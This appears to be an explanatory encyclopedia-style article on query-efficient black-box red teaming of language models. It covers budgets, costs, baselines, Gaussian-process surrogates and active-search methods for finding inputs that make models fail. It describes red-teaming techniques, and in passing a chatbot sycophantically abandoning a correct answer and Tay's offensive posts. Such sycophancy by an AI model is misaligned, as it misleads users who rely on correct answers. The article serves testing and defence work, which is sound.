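# Query-efficient black-box red teaming of generative language models

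## The problem of testing a model that can only be queried

Query-efficient black-box red teaming searches for inputs that make a generative language model misbehave, when testers can see only the model's outputs and can query it only a limited number of times. A generative language model is a program that produces text in response to text, and chatbots are its most familiar use. Red teaming takes its name from military and computer-security exercises in which one group plays the attacker. The US standards agency NIST defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* in its glossary as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system".

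Many people use "red teaming" to mean AI testing of any kind. In *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, researchers at Georgetown University's CSET object to this usage because red teaming is one phase in a longer process. The distinction matters when reading results, because a benchmark puts the same questions to every model and yields a score, while a red team looks for problems and may choose its questions based on earlier failures.

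### Black-box access and the people who have it

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, classify testers' access by how much of the system is available to them. With black-box access, a tester can write inputs and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave each possible next word. With white-box access, the tester has the whole model and can inspect its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its internal activity on a given input, use gradients to calculate how a small change would affect the output, and train the model further.

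Black-box testers can run a fixed test set, write inputs by hand, try inputs that worked against another model, or run any automatic search that needs only outputs. They cannot follow gradients towards a failure or look inside the model to find out why it failed, so they can guide their search only with general knowledge and the answers to earlier queries.

Casper and colleagues think black-box access is too little for a serious audit. There are so many possible inputs that testers rely on rules of thumb to choose relevant ones, which biases their results. A black-box tester also cannot examine a safety filter separately from the model behind it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor should get, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system, requires no knowledge of the internals, and suits AI systems, which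 are easy to query repeatedly. Both views can be right, because black-box testing gives good evidence about the inputs that someone tried and much weaker evidence about all the others.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that AI companies often limit outside evaluators to queries and outputs, sometimes with the model's written intermediate reasoning. These evaluators include nonprofits, government institutes and contractors, such as the outsourcing firms whose staff were interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025). OpenAI said in September 2026 that outside groups would be able to test its models during training as well as before launch. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, the company had not set access terms, so it is unclear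 whether those groups will see more than outputs.

Buyers of a model service are also limited to querying the model, because the provider keeps the weights. A shop that builds an assistant on a rented model, for example, sends text to the provider's programming interface (API) and gets text back. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) points out that domain experts, small companies and individual developers increasingly have to red-team such systems themselves, without a large organisation's infrastructure.

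Developers who own a model's weights can inspect its internals, and often do, but they still have reasons to test the finished product by querying it. In *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) mention the security risk of exposing a model's parameters and the cost of running a large model. Querying the product also tests the model together with its filters and standing instructions, as customers use it.

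### One test from start to finish

Suppose a user asks a chatbot which planet is the largest, and it correctly answers Jupiter. The user objects that the answer is Saturn, and the chatbot apologises and agrees. This failure is harmless here but could be serious in a conversation about a drug dose. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of failure as an example, in which a model outputs "I made a mistake" although its earlier answers were right.

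A red team that wants to know when this happens first chooses a *test case*, which is one input, or one conversation, to send to the model. Here the test case is the question about planets together with the user's objection. The model that receives it is the *target model* (some papers write "victim model"). A *judge* then scores the target model's answer. The judge may be a person, a small program, a classifier trained for the purpose, or another language model with written instructions. Every kind of judge makes some errors. For example, a program that searches for the phrase "I made a mistake" takes almost no compute, but it will miss a chatbot that concedes in other words. If the judge scores the answer as bad, the test case is a *failure* (some papers write "positive test case").

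The last step is to record the result. An efficient search depends on these records, because without using them a red team would choose its five-hundredth test with no more information than its first. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a testing system from Microsoft Research that runs in rounds of seven steps. In each round, the system reads its past results, chooses a risk category and a strategy, looks up a related known case if there is one, writes a new test, runs it on the target model, passes the answer to the judge, and saves the prompt, the response, the judgement and the origin of the test.

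### The formal problem

Lee and colleagues give the problem a compact mathematical form. Let U be the set of all possible inputs and G the target model, so that G(u) is its answer to the input u. Let R be the judge, which reads the input and the answer together and returns a number between −1 and 1. The score of an input is then

f(u) = R(u, G(u)),

and a test case is a failure when f(u) is above 0. If the chatbot holds to Jupiter, the judge might return −0.9; if it agrees on Saturn, 0.8. The red team knows the inner workings of neither G nor R. It sees the answer and the score.

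The *query budget*, N, is the number of calls to the target model that the red team may make. Out of U it chooses a set T of N test cases, and the failures among them form the set

T⁺ = {t in T : f(t) > 0}.

The aim is to make T⁺ as large as possible while keeping its members different from one another. Lee and colleagues express the second requirement as a limit on how much the failures' wording may overlap, since a thousand rephrasings of the Saturn objection would teach a developer little more than one would.

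U contains every text anyone could type, so it is far too large to search. The red team therefore starts by assembling a *candidate pool*, a list of inputs to choose from. Lee and colleagues took some of their pools from existing dialogue datasets and generated others with language models. One pool held a million generated utterances, and their budget of 20,000 queries was enough to test one in fifty. For the planet example, a pool might contain many thousands of objections to correct answers, some polite and some furious, on subjects from astronomy to tax law.

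The red team can read every u in the pool without querying the model, but it learns f(u) only by making a query. An answer scored −0.1 came closer to failing than one scored −0.9, so a search that keeps the graded scores has more information than one that records only passes and failures. Huang and colleagues use a stricter judge, which returns 1 or 0. The notation treats f(u) as a fixed number, although many models give different answers to the same input.

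### What counts as a query, and why queries run out

A *query* is a call to the target model, but each test also involves calls to other models. The judge has to read the answer, and a judge that is itself a large language model can cost as much as the target. There may also be a cheap classifier that reads only the input. In the planet example, it might rate how forceful the user's objection is. Lee and colleagues count these classifier calls separately from calls to the target. Some of their methods run the classifier over the entire candidate pool but query the target on only N inputs, and they describe the extra cost as usually negligible next to that of querying a complex model. That is fair for a small toxicity classifier, but it would be a poor assumption if a large language model rated the inputs.

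Conversations complicate the count further, because a test with five user turns can require five answers from the target. Huang and colleagues count the unique queries that reach the target model, and they note that a method may spread some of these queries over several test objectives if what it learns for one is useful for another. With agents, meaning language models that act through tools such as a browser or a file system, one test may be a whole episode. Zhang and colleagues set the budget as a number of rounds, in each of which the target either answers a single prompt or completes an episode with simulated tools. *Learning to Coordinate* (2026) sets it in tokens, the word fragments by which providers bill, and counts the tokens used for the search's planning and revision as well as those used for the tests. This is stricter, because a method can make few calls to the target while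 using many tokens to decide what to ask. Comparing two methods "per query" therefore means little without knowing what each one counts.

Price is the most obvious reason to limit the number of queries. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists one of the strongest current models at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those rates, a hypothetical short chat test with 200 input tokens and 300 output tokens costs a little over one cent, so 20,000 tests cost about $270. A hypothetical agent episode that reads 200,000 tokens and writes 10,000 costs about $2 before any discount for repeated text, so 20,000 episodes cost about $40,000. Price therefore limits tests of agents much more than tests of plain chat.

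Providers also cap how many requests a customer may send in a given time. Charnock and colleagues warn that these caps may prevent evaluators who can test only the public version of a model from reaching statistically significant results.

Human judgement is more limited than either. A person who labels one answer a minute gets through 480 in an eight-hour day, so 20,000 answers would take about 42 working days. Lee and colleagues suggest that a red team could ration human labels instead, but they leave this to future work.

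Release dates also limit the time for testing. SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test its Astra model before release but received four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). SecureBio reduced the scope of its work. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, at least 20 days are often necessary. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluation group, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice. SecureBio was measuring capabilities rather than searching for bad answers, but red teams face the same release schedules.

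### How the field got here

Developers first tested models with hand-written tests. They paid people to talk to a model and try to make it fail, or they wrote sentence templates and filled in the blanks. This worked, but it was expensive, and it could miss embarrassing failures because testers found only what they thought of and had time to try. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its Twitter chatbot, Tay, within 16 hours of release, after users provoked it into racist and sexually charged posts that went out to more than 50,000 followers. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one.

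Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, began from that episode and proposed using one language model to write tests for another. They had a large model continue a list of questions to ask someone and collected half a million questions. They sent these to a chatbot built on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher model, and a smaller classifier labelled the replies. It marked 3.7% of them as offensive, giving 18,444 failures without any hand-written tests. For comparison, the team used a human-written collection of 2,598 opening questions.

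Perez and colleagues presented the method as a complement to human testers. A model that writes tests has biases and will neglect some subjects, and a flawed classifier can miss whole kinds of failure. The experiment and Gopher are now dated, but systems from 2026, such as the one by Zhang and colleagues, still divide the work among a test writer, a target and a judge. Fixed lists of tests have held up less well. Huang and colleagues found that models from 2025 had almost perfect scores on a public test set from February 2024 for the failure in the planet example. Methods that learned from the target model's own answers kept finding failures in newer models.

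Perez and colleagues could use many queries because most of them worked at the company that had built the target. Their more refined test generators learned from the questions that had made the target fail, so the target first had to answer all of the half million questions. Lee and colleagues consider this requirement prohibitive for a red team with only black-box access and a limited number of queries.

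## What it costs to test every candidate

Without a better method, a red team can draw inputs from the candidate pool at random, send each one to the target model and keep the failures. The number of queries this takes per failure depends on the *base rate*, p, which is the share of inputs in the pool that would make the model fail.

### How many queries a failure takes

Let W be the average number of queries that a random tester needs to find a failure. The tester has to spend one query in any case. With probability p this query finds a failure and the search is over. With probability 1 − p it does not, and the tester is back at the start with W more queries to expect. So

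W = 1 + (1 − p)W,

and therefore W = 1/p. If one input in a hundred fails, a failure costs 100 queries on average, and if one in a thousand does, it costs 1,000.

The average is a poor guide to any single search, though. The chance that n random queries find nothing is (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.1% and n = 1,000, this is about 37%. Reducing it to 5% takes about 3,000 queries. The formula assumes random draws, and a tester who works down the list in order may use the whole query budget on similar, harmless inputs. It also allows the same input to be drawn twice, which makes little difference while the budget is a small part of the pool.

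Lee and colleagues measured how often random tests fail in several pools. Their main target was BlenderBot-3B, an open chatbot with three billion parameters, and their judge was a classifier that detects offensive dialogue. In a pool of a million questions written by the language model Bloom, 0.8% of random tests were failures, so finding one took 125 queries on average and the full budget of 20,000 queries found about 160. In a pool from Bot Adversarial Dialogue, a dataset in which people had deliberately provoked a chatbot, the rate was 25.2%, so finding a failure took about four queries and the full budget found about 5,040.

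The base rate depends on the pool, the target and the judge. On the adversarial pool, 35.5% of random tests produced failures against a sarcastic chatbot running on GPT-3.5, compared with 10.7% against a friendly chatbot running on the same model. When GPT-3 continued a set of opening phrases, 34.1% of random tests produced failures if the judge scored toxicity and 24.1% if it scored profanity.

These models are now old, and plain requests produce fewer failures in their successors. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 maintained a high rate of harmless responses to single harmful requests. As failures become rarer, random testing takes more queries to find each one. If p falls from 1% to 0.1%, it takes ten times as many on average.

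### The most that a better method can gain

With N queries, random testing finds pN failures on average. A perfect method would find N, one per query, so no method can beat random testing by more than a factor of 1/p. That limit is 125 when p is 0.8% and about 4 when p is 25.2%.

The size of the pool also limits the gain. A pool of M inputs contains only pM failures, so a method that only selects from the pool can find at most M/N times the pN failures expected from random selection. The greatest possible gain from selection is therefore 1/p or M/N, whichever is smaller. The table applies this limit to six of the pools that Lee and colleagues tested on BlenderBot-3B with 20,000 queries. The pool sizes and failure rates are theirs, and the other columns are calculated from them.

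| Pool | Inputs | Failure rate of random tests | Queries per failure | Failures in the whole pool | Greatest gain from selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions written by Bloom | 1,000,000 | 0.8% | 125 | 8,000 | 50 times |
| Questions written by OPT-66B, another language model | 500,000 | 4.2% | 24 | 21,000 | 24 times |
| ConvAI2 (dialogue dataset) | 116,000 | 1.1% | 91 | 1,300 | 5.8 times |
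| DailyDialog (dialogue dataset) | 72,000 | 2.4% | 42 | 1,700 | 3.6 times |
| Empathetic Dialogues (dialogue dataset) | 63,000 | 2.8% | 36 | 1,800 | 3.2 times |
| Bot Adversarial Dialogue | 63,000 | 25.2% | 4 | 15,900 | 3.2 times |

The ConvAI2 row shows why the pool's size matters. Failures are nearly as rare there as among Bloom's questions, so 1/p suggests a possible gain of 91 times. But 20,000 queries cover a sixth of the pool, and a perfect selector would run out of failures after about 1,300 queries. To find more, a method has to edit the inputs or write new ones. Tripling the random rate achieves almost all the gain that selection can provide on Empathetic Dialogues, but only a small part of the possible gain on Bloom's questions.

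*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) studied which strategy from a fixed library of 30 published test strategies to try first on each of 100 test goals. With the library in random order, the first attempt succeeded on 15% of the goals for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 18% for Gemma-4-26B and 5% for GPT-5.2, so better ordering could multiply the first-attempt success rate by at most about 7, 6 and 20. Sorting the library by each strategy's past success rate raised the figures to 92%, 59% and 36%. The rate rose about 6 times on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, close to the limit, and about 7 times on GPT-5.2, far below the limit of 20.

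The random-order figures are rough. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, success rose from 15% on the first attempt to 72% within three, which is too steep a rise if each goal had its own random order. Every goal probably got the same order, with a strong strategy in second or third place.

### Four baselines and what each has to know

Lee and colleagues compared their search with four simpler methods, which differ in how much a red team must know before starting. Random choice needs no preparation. Each test takes one call to the target and one to the judge.

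To rank the inputs, the red team scores the whole pool with an offensiveness classifier. It then sends the N highest-scoring inputs to the target, on the assumption that offensive inputs draw offensive answers. To check this, the researchers calculated the correlation between the input's score and the judge's score for the exchange, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.24 among Bloom's questions, 0.35 in Empathetic Dialogues, 0.41 in ConvAI2 and 0.46 among OPT-66B's questions. Squaring these correlations shows that the input score accounts for between 6% and 21% of the variation in the judge's scores. Even these figures may be too high, because the judge read the input together with the answer, so an offensive input could raise the judge's score by itself.

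A weak signal can still be useful when failures are rare. Among Bloom's questions, 7.8% of the 20,000 top-ranked inputs were failures, against 0.8% of random ones. Testing that top 2% of the pool would find about 1,560 failures, roughly a fifth of the total. The rest were among questions that looked less offensive, which this ranking would reach late or never. With GPT-3, where the judge scored only the continuation, the ranking did worse than chance. Of the top-ranked phrases, 24.0% led to a toxic continuation, against 34.1% of random phrases. Ranking inputs by offensiveness would not help with the chatbot that changes its answer from Jupiter to Saturn, since a polite objection can work as well as a rude one.

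The remaining two baselines, proposed by Perez and colleagues, write new test cases instead of choosing old ones. Both start from a pool of inputs that the target has already answered and the judge has already scored. In *few-shot generation*, the program draws five inputs from the pool, puts them in a numbered list of questions, and has a language model write the sixth. It makes a new draw for each test, so the examples vary. The draw heavily favours inputs that have already made the target fail, because the chance of picking an input u is proportional to exp(f(u)/0.1), where f(u) is the judge's score. An input that scored 0.8 is therefore about 3,000 times as likely to be picked as one that scored 0.

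*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on chosen examples, in this case the inputs that failed. The researchers trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters on 90% of these inputs and used the other 10% to choose the training settings. The trained model then writes questions without examples in its prompt, because the training has shifted it towards the kind of question that fails.

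### Queries that the budget leaves out

Few-shot generation and fine-tuning use queries to collect the answers they learn from, as well as to run the tests they produce. For Bloom's questions, this takes 1,020,000 queries, a million to prepare and 20,000 to test. Random choice and ranking use only the 20,000 test queries. Lee and colleagues point out that the extra queries give the two generators an unfair advantage over their own method, which doesn't use those answers.

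Of the 20,000 questions that the fine-tuned model wrote from Bloom's pool, 12.0%, or about 2,400, were failures. The million preparatory calls had already produced about 8,000. Counting both, there were about 10,400 failures in 1,020,000 calls, a rate of 1.0%, hardly better than the 0.8% of random testing.

This calculation puts the generators at a disadvantage by counting preparation that is done only once. The preparation matters less if the trained model goes on to write millions of tests, or if the red team already has the answers from earlier work. A team could also prepare with a sample of the pool, but with Bloom's questions, using half the query budget on random tests would yield only about 80 failures to learn from.

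Newer methods also use many queries that are easy to overlook. Some train a model to write tests by reinforcement learning. The model is rewarded whenever its test succeeds, and each reward requires an answer from the target. According to *Agent Against Agent* (2026), this typically takes many queries, for example 10,000, and can cost more than $100 with a model such as GPT-5. In the experiments for *AutoPI* (2026), one training stage of such a system made 28,800 calls to the target and used two GPUs for 13 hours. The paper that introduced that system did not report what training required.

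Measuring past success rates also takes attempts. The rates for the 30 strategies in *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* came from a separate set of 50 goals. Trying each strategy on each goal takes 1,500 attempts, whereas the evaluation allowed at most five attempts on each of 100 goals, or 500. Sorting by past success is therefore efficient only for a team that already has the records.

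### What a test costs in 2026

If each test costs c and finds a failure with probability p, random testing costs c/p on average for each failure found. The price of a test therefore matters most when failures are rare.

Testing every candidate costs little for plain chat. *TraceBench* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. At the length assumed earlier for a short chat test, each test costs one cent, so the 1,020,000 calls needed for either generator cost about $10,200. The same calls to MiniMax M2.7, at $0.30 and $1.20, would cost about $430.

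Conversations cost more. *AMT-X* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) breaks down the spending on 42 test conversations with six target models. The average conversation cost $0.067, of which $0.046 went to the target and $0.020 to the model that wrote the tester's side. The target's share was about 70%, but it was lower as a share of the full cost because the breakdown omits the judge.

Agents cost far more to test. In *SIR*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Running 50 tasks once cost about $25 with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the target, $150 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $250 with Claude Opus 4.8, or between $0.50 and $5 a run. Writing the tests cost about $1 per 50 runs, and analysing the failures cost at most $10. Target runs therefore accounted for at least 93% of the total cost for the two Claude models and at least 69% for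 Gemini. The researchers allowed up to ten attempts per task, and ten full rounds on Opus 4.8 would cost about $2,500 in target runs alone. At $5 a run and a base rate of 1%, random testing costs about $500 per failure found.

Ordinary agent evaluations cost about as much. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of one public comparison, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, at about $40,000 for 21,730 runs, or $1.84 each. Long tasks cost several times more. In *Video2World* (2026), where coding agents had up to three hours to build a simulated world from video, an average run cost about $14 with Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5 and about $6 with GPT-6 Astra. At $14 a run, 20,000 queries would cost $280,000.

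Querying the target is not always the largest expense. In *AutoRISE* (2026), three judges read the full prompt and response of every test, and judging took between 54% and 72% of the spending. In *LongSearchEval* (2026), an ordinary evaluation of how well models search the web, judging cost less than collecting the answers, at about $1,131 compared with $1,812. The model that writes the tests can also limit the speed of testing. In the *AutoPI* experiments, the same two GPUs could produce about 100 attempts a minute with one method and about 2 with another, although the target did the same work per attempt. The comparison therefore also gave each method a budget in generated tokens.

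Reducing the number of tests still helps when the judge is the main expense, because a test that nobody runs needs no judge.

### When brute force is the right choice

Random or exhaustive testing makes sense when the target is cheap to query or the pool of candidates is small. A million answers from a small model cost a few hundred dollars, which may be less than the wages of an engineer to set up a cleverer search. Perez and colleagues used 2,598 human-written questions for comparison. Testing all of them on Claude Fable 5.2 would cost about $35 at list price, assuming short answers, so there would be no need to choose among them.

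A high base rate of failures also favors random testing. If a quarter of the pool fails, a red team will soon have more failures than its developers can read, so finding them faster is of little use. Random tests can also all run at once, whereas a search that learns from its results has to wait for them.

A test that is affordable once can become expensive when a developer repeats it for every new version of a model. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts the cost of a single pass over a set of agent tasks at from several hundred dollars to more than $2,200, and a development cycle can include dozens of passes.

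Sometimes the red team wants to know the base rate, for instance to compare two versions of a model on the same pool. It then has to sample at random, even if that takes many queries, because a search that favours likely failures will give a rate well above p.

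## Predicting which untested input will fail

A search can improve on random testing when similar inputs tend to fail alike, because past results then help predict the next one. For example, a chatbot that correctly names Jupiter as the largest planet but switches to Saturn when a user insists on it will probably also switch from Everest to K2 as the tallest mountain when a user insists on K2. One result therefore helps predict how the chatbot will respond to similar inputs that haven't been tested.

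### Evidence that similar inputs fail alike

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, tested this assumption on two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B. They collected five answers from each model to each of 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark. Because the models choose their words partly at random, a prompt that passes five times may still fail on the sixth. In a separate run, they collected 150 answers per prompt. Of the 4,923 prompts that Qwen had passed all five times, 16.0% failed at least once in this run, as did 3.8% of the 5,610 that Gemma had passed all five times.

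They then checked whether they could use the first five answers to find these hidden failures. One method ranked prompts by how many of their 20 most similar prompts had already failed. The top tenth contained 2.3 times as many hidden failures as a random tenth for Qwen, and 1.8 times as many for Gemma. A trained classifier raised the figures to 2.5 and 1.9. The researchers withheld the results of other prompts with the same intent, so the gain doesn't come from matching a prompt with its paraphrases.

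Similarity therefore predicts failure here, but only modestly. A perfect ranking would have reached 6.2 times the random rate for Qwen and 10 times for Gemma. Putting the longest prompts first reached 1.6 times the random rate for Gemma but did worse than chance for Qwen. Some of the signal from similarity may come from the judge, which agreed with a human on 80% of a sample of 200 answers. If the judge mislabels similar answers in the same way, similar prompts will seem to fail together more often than they do.

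### From text to a forecast

A program can measure how similar two texts are by comparing their *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that represent the texts. Embedding models give similar lists to texts with similar meanings, so two polite objections about planets would have nearby embeddings, and a question about tax law would be further away. Lee and colleagues used a ready-made sentence model to produce the embeddings. In some versions of their method, they appended each input's own offensiveness score to its embedding.

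A *surrogate model* is a cheap statistical model that predicts the judge's score for untested inputs from past results. A very simple one counts neighbours. Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2012), in *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying*, used this rule with the 50 nearest neighbours of each item:

chance of failing = (0.1 + failures among tested neighbours) / (1 + tested neighbours).

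An input with no tested neighbours is given a 10% chance of failing. After one neighbour fails, the forecast rises to 55%, and after one passes, it falls to 5%. This forecasting rule is fast, but it gives a near-duplicate the same weight as the fiftieth-nearest neighbour, and it ignores whether an answer passed easily or barely.

### The Gaussian process

A *Gaussian process* is a surrogate model that uses both the distance between inputs and the size of each score. It treats the unknown scores of all inputs as draws from one joint bell-curve distribution, in which nearby inputs have strongly correlated scores. Before any test, every input has the same forecast, which consists of an expected score (the *prior mean*) and the uncertainty around it (the *prior standard deviation*). Each result then changes the forecasts for nearby inputs a lot and those for distant inputs hardly at all.

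Suppose the red team has tested n inputs. Let y be the list of their scores, m the prior mean and s the prior standard deviation. Let K be the table of covariances between every pair of tested inputs, and k the list of covariances between an untested input u and each tested one. (A covariance is a correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, so here it is the correlation times s².) The updated forecast for u is

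mean(u) = m + kᵀK⁻¹(y − m),

variance(u) = s² − kᵀK⁻¹k.

The term y − m is the difference between the observed scores and the expected ones. Multiplying by k gives more weight to the differences for tested inputs that are similar to the untested one. Multiplying by K⁻¹, the inverse of the table, discounts tests that duplicate each other, so that ten nearly identical objections about Saturn don't count as ten separate pieces of evidence. The scores y do not appear in the variance, so how much a test reduces uncertainty depends on which input the red team tested, not on how the target answered.

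With one observation the formulas become simple. If ρ is the correlation between u and the tested input, then

mean(u) = m + ρ(y − m), standard deviation(u) = s√(1 − ρ²).

With a prior mean of −0.8 and a prior standard deviation of 0.5, an untested input has about a 5% chance of failing, meaning it scores above 0. The red team tests one objection and the judge returns 0.4, which is 1.2 above the expected score. A close rephrasing, with correlation 0.9, then has a mean of −0.8 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.22, so its chance of failing rises to about 90%. An input with correlation 0.2 has a mean of −0.56 and a standard deviation of 0.49, so its chance rises only to about 13%.

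The correlations come from the embeddings. Lee and colleagues calculate the covariance of two inputs as

s² exp(−Σᵢ |cᵢ − dᵢ|^ν / βᵢ),

where cᵢ and dᵢ are the i-th numbers in the two embeddings. (They print the formula without the minus sign, which must be a slip, because inputs would then become more alike as they moved apart.) The exponent ν controls how smoothly scores vary. The constants βᵢ set how quickly the correlation fades along each dimension of the embedding, and the program fits them to the results so far. If scores don't change along some dimension, the fit can give it a large β, which removes most of its influence. The fit can only learn this from test results, and early in a search there are few.

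Inverting K takes the most computation, and the amount grows with the cube of the number of tests. Using 20,000 results takes about 8,000 times as much computation as using 1,000, so Lee and colleagues fit their predictive model to a sample of the past results.

### Choosing the next test

The surrogate gives each untested input a mean and a standard deviation. An *acquisition function* turns these into one number by which to rank the inputs. A widely used choice is *expected improvement*, the average amount by which an input's score will exceed a reference value f⁺, counting a score below the reference as zero improvement:

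EI(u) = E[max(f(u) − f⁺, 0)].

For a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this average has an exact formula. Write the score as μ + σt, where t follows the standard bell curve, and let z = (μ − f⁺)/σ. The score exceeds f⁺ when t is greater than −z. Averaging μ − f⁺ + σt over those values of t gives

EI = (μ − f⁺)Φ(z) + σφ(z),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ the area under it to the left of a point. Φ(z) is also the probability that the score exceeds the reference.

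The table applies the formula to four invented inputs. The reference value is 0, the line between a pass and a failure.

| Input | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of failing | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.6 | 0.3 | 2% | 0.003 |
| B | −0.3 | 0.6 | 31% | 0.119 |
| C | −0.1 | 0.1 | 16% | 0.008 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.05 | 84% | 0.054 |

For B, z is −0.5, and the formula gives −0.3 × 0.309 + 0.6 × 0.352 = 0.119. For D, z is 1, and the result is 0.05 × 0.841 + 0.05 × 0.242 = 0.054. A red team using expected improvement would therefore test B, though D is far more likely to fail. If B fails, its expected score is about 0.39, compared with about 0.06 for D. A red team that wants the best chance of a failure from its next query should test D, and one that is looking for severe failures should test B.

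Expected improvement comes from *Bayesian optimisation*, a family of methods for finding a function's maximum with few evaluations. There, the reference is usually the best score so far, which works well for finding the single worst input but poorly for finding many failures. Once the red team finds an input that scores 0.8, the reference rises to 0.8, B's expected improvement drops to 0.008 and D's to practically zero, although D is as likely to fail as before. Lee and colleagues avoid this by capping the score used in their reference at 0, so finding a severe failure doesn't push the expected improvement of milder ones towards zero.

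Other acquisition functions include the probability that an input will fail and Thompson sampling, which draws one plausible score for each input from its forecast and tests the input with the highest draw.

### Searching for as many failures as possible

Garnett and colleagues call the second goal *active search*. A searcher has a fixed number of queries to find targets in a finite pool of items, without knowing which few items are targets. The value of the search is the number of targets found, u = Σyᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 if the i-th query finds a target and 0 otherwise. *Nonmyopic Multifidelity Active Search* (2021) describes this as Bayesian optimisation with yes-or-no observations and a reward that adds up over all the queries.

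Active search also differs from training an accurate classifier. In *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts*, Coleman, Chou and colleagues (2020) looked for rare kinds of object among 639,906 images, with 2,000 labels for each kind. Labelling the images most likely to show the object found 74.5% of its examples, compared with 57.2% when they labelled the images the classifier was least certain about. The two methods produced almost equally accurate classifiers, so a red team that judged its search by the accuracy of its surrogate would have missed the difference.

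For active search there is a best possible policy, and Garnett and colleagues derive it by reasoning backwards from the last query. With one query left, the searcher should test the input with the highest chance of failing, since nothing learned from it can be of use later. With two queries left, the value of testing input x is

p(x) + p(x)·P₁ + (1 − p(x))·P₀.

Here p(x) is the chance that x fails, P₁ is the highest chance of failure among the remaining inputs if x fails, and P₀ is the highest if x passes. The searcher computes this value for every input and tests the input with the highest. With three queries left, the searcher nests the same calculation one level deeper, and adds another level for each earlier query, back to the first query.

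A small example from their paper, with numbers added, shows why this can beat *greedy* search, which always tests the input most likely to fail. Suppose two rephrasings of the Saturn objection each have a 30% chance of failing and are certain to fail or pass together, while an unrelated input has a 40% chance of failing. With two queries, a greedy searcher tests the unrelated input and then a rephrasing, for an expected 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 failures. Another searcher starts with a rephrasing, then tests the other rephrasing if the first fails, or the unrelated input if it passes. The expected total is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.88 failures.

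Red teaming with a limited query budget involves a trade-off between *exploitation*, which means querying where failures are already likely, and *exploration*, which means querying other areas to learn about them. The optimal policy balances the two without a separate rule because it gives extra value to a query that reveals a group of failures later queries can use. This extra value shrinks as the budget runs out.

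Planning queries several steps ahead quickly becomes too slow to compute, because each step multiplies the work by the number of inputs in the pool and by the two possible outcomes. Looking ℓ steps ahead in a pool of n inputs therefore takes on the order of (2n)^ℓ operations. Garnett and colleagues timed this on a network of 38,079 scientific papers. Choosing one query took two milliseconds when looking one step ahead and 166 seconds when looking two steps ahead. They estimated 146 days for three steps and 30,500 years for four. Discarding papers that could not be the best choice cut the times for two, three and four steps to 0.2 seconds, 15 seconds and 12 minutes, but planning over a budget of hundreds of queries remained infeasible.

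They also proved that for any two horizons, there are search problems in which the longer one finds more targets by an arbitrarily large factor. The proof uses groups of inputs, where the inputs in each group either all fail or all pass. A searcher who looks ℓ steps ahead cannot tell a group of ℓ inputs from a much larger one, and will prefer the small group if its chance of failing is slightly higher.

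Suppose a pool has 1,000 groups of 1,000 inputs, where each group has a 1% chance of consisting entirely of failures, and 1,000 unrelated single inputs, each with a 1.1% chance of failing. With 1,000 queries, a greedy searcher tests the single inputs and finds about 11 failures. A searcher who looks two steps ahead tests one input from each group until one fails, which takes about 100 queries, and then stays in that group, for an expected total of about 900 failures.

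The measured differences are much smaller. Garnett and colleagues searched a network of papers for those from one machine-learning conference, starting from a single known example. In 500 queries, looking one step ahead found 167 on average, two steps 180 and three steps 187, while random choice would have found about 29. Most of the gain over random choice therefore came from the surrogate, and looking three steps ahead instead of one found 12% more papers.

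### An affordable way to look ahead

Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues (2018) proved in *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery* that no polynomial-time method can guarantee, on every active search problem, even a fixed fraction of the targets the optimal policy would be expected to find. Their proof constructs problems in which a small set of items encodes the location of a large group of targets, and a polynomial-time method will almost certainly never examine that set.

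They then proposed an approximation that works well on less contrived problems. It assumes that after the next query the searcher will spend all r remaining queries at once, on the r inputs that then look likeliest to fail. The value of testing x becomes

p(x) + p(x)·S₁ + (1 − p(x))·S₀,

where S₁ is the sum of the r highest chances among the remaining inputs if x fails, and S₀ is the same sum if x passes. The formula has the same shape as the exact one for two remaining queries, with a sum over r inputs in place of the single best. It is exact for the last two queries and approximate before that. The method, which they call *efficient nonmyopic search* (ENS), needs no setting to control how much it explores.

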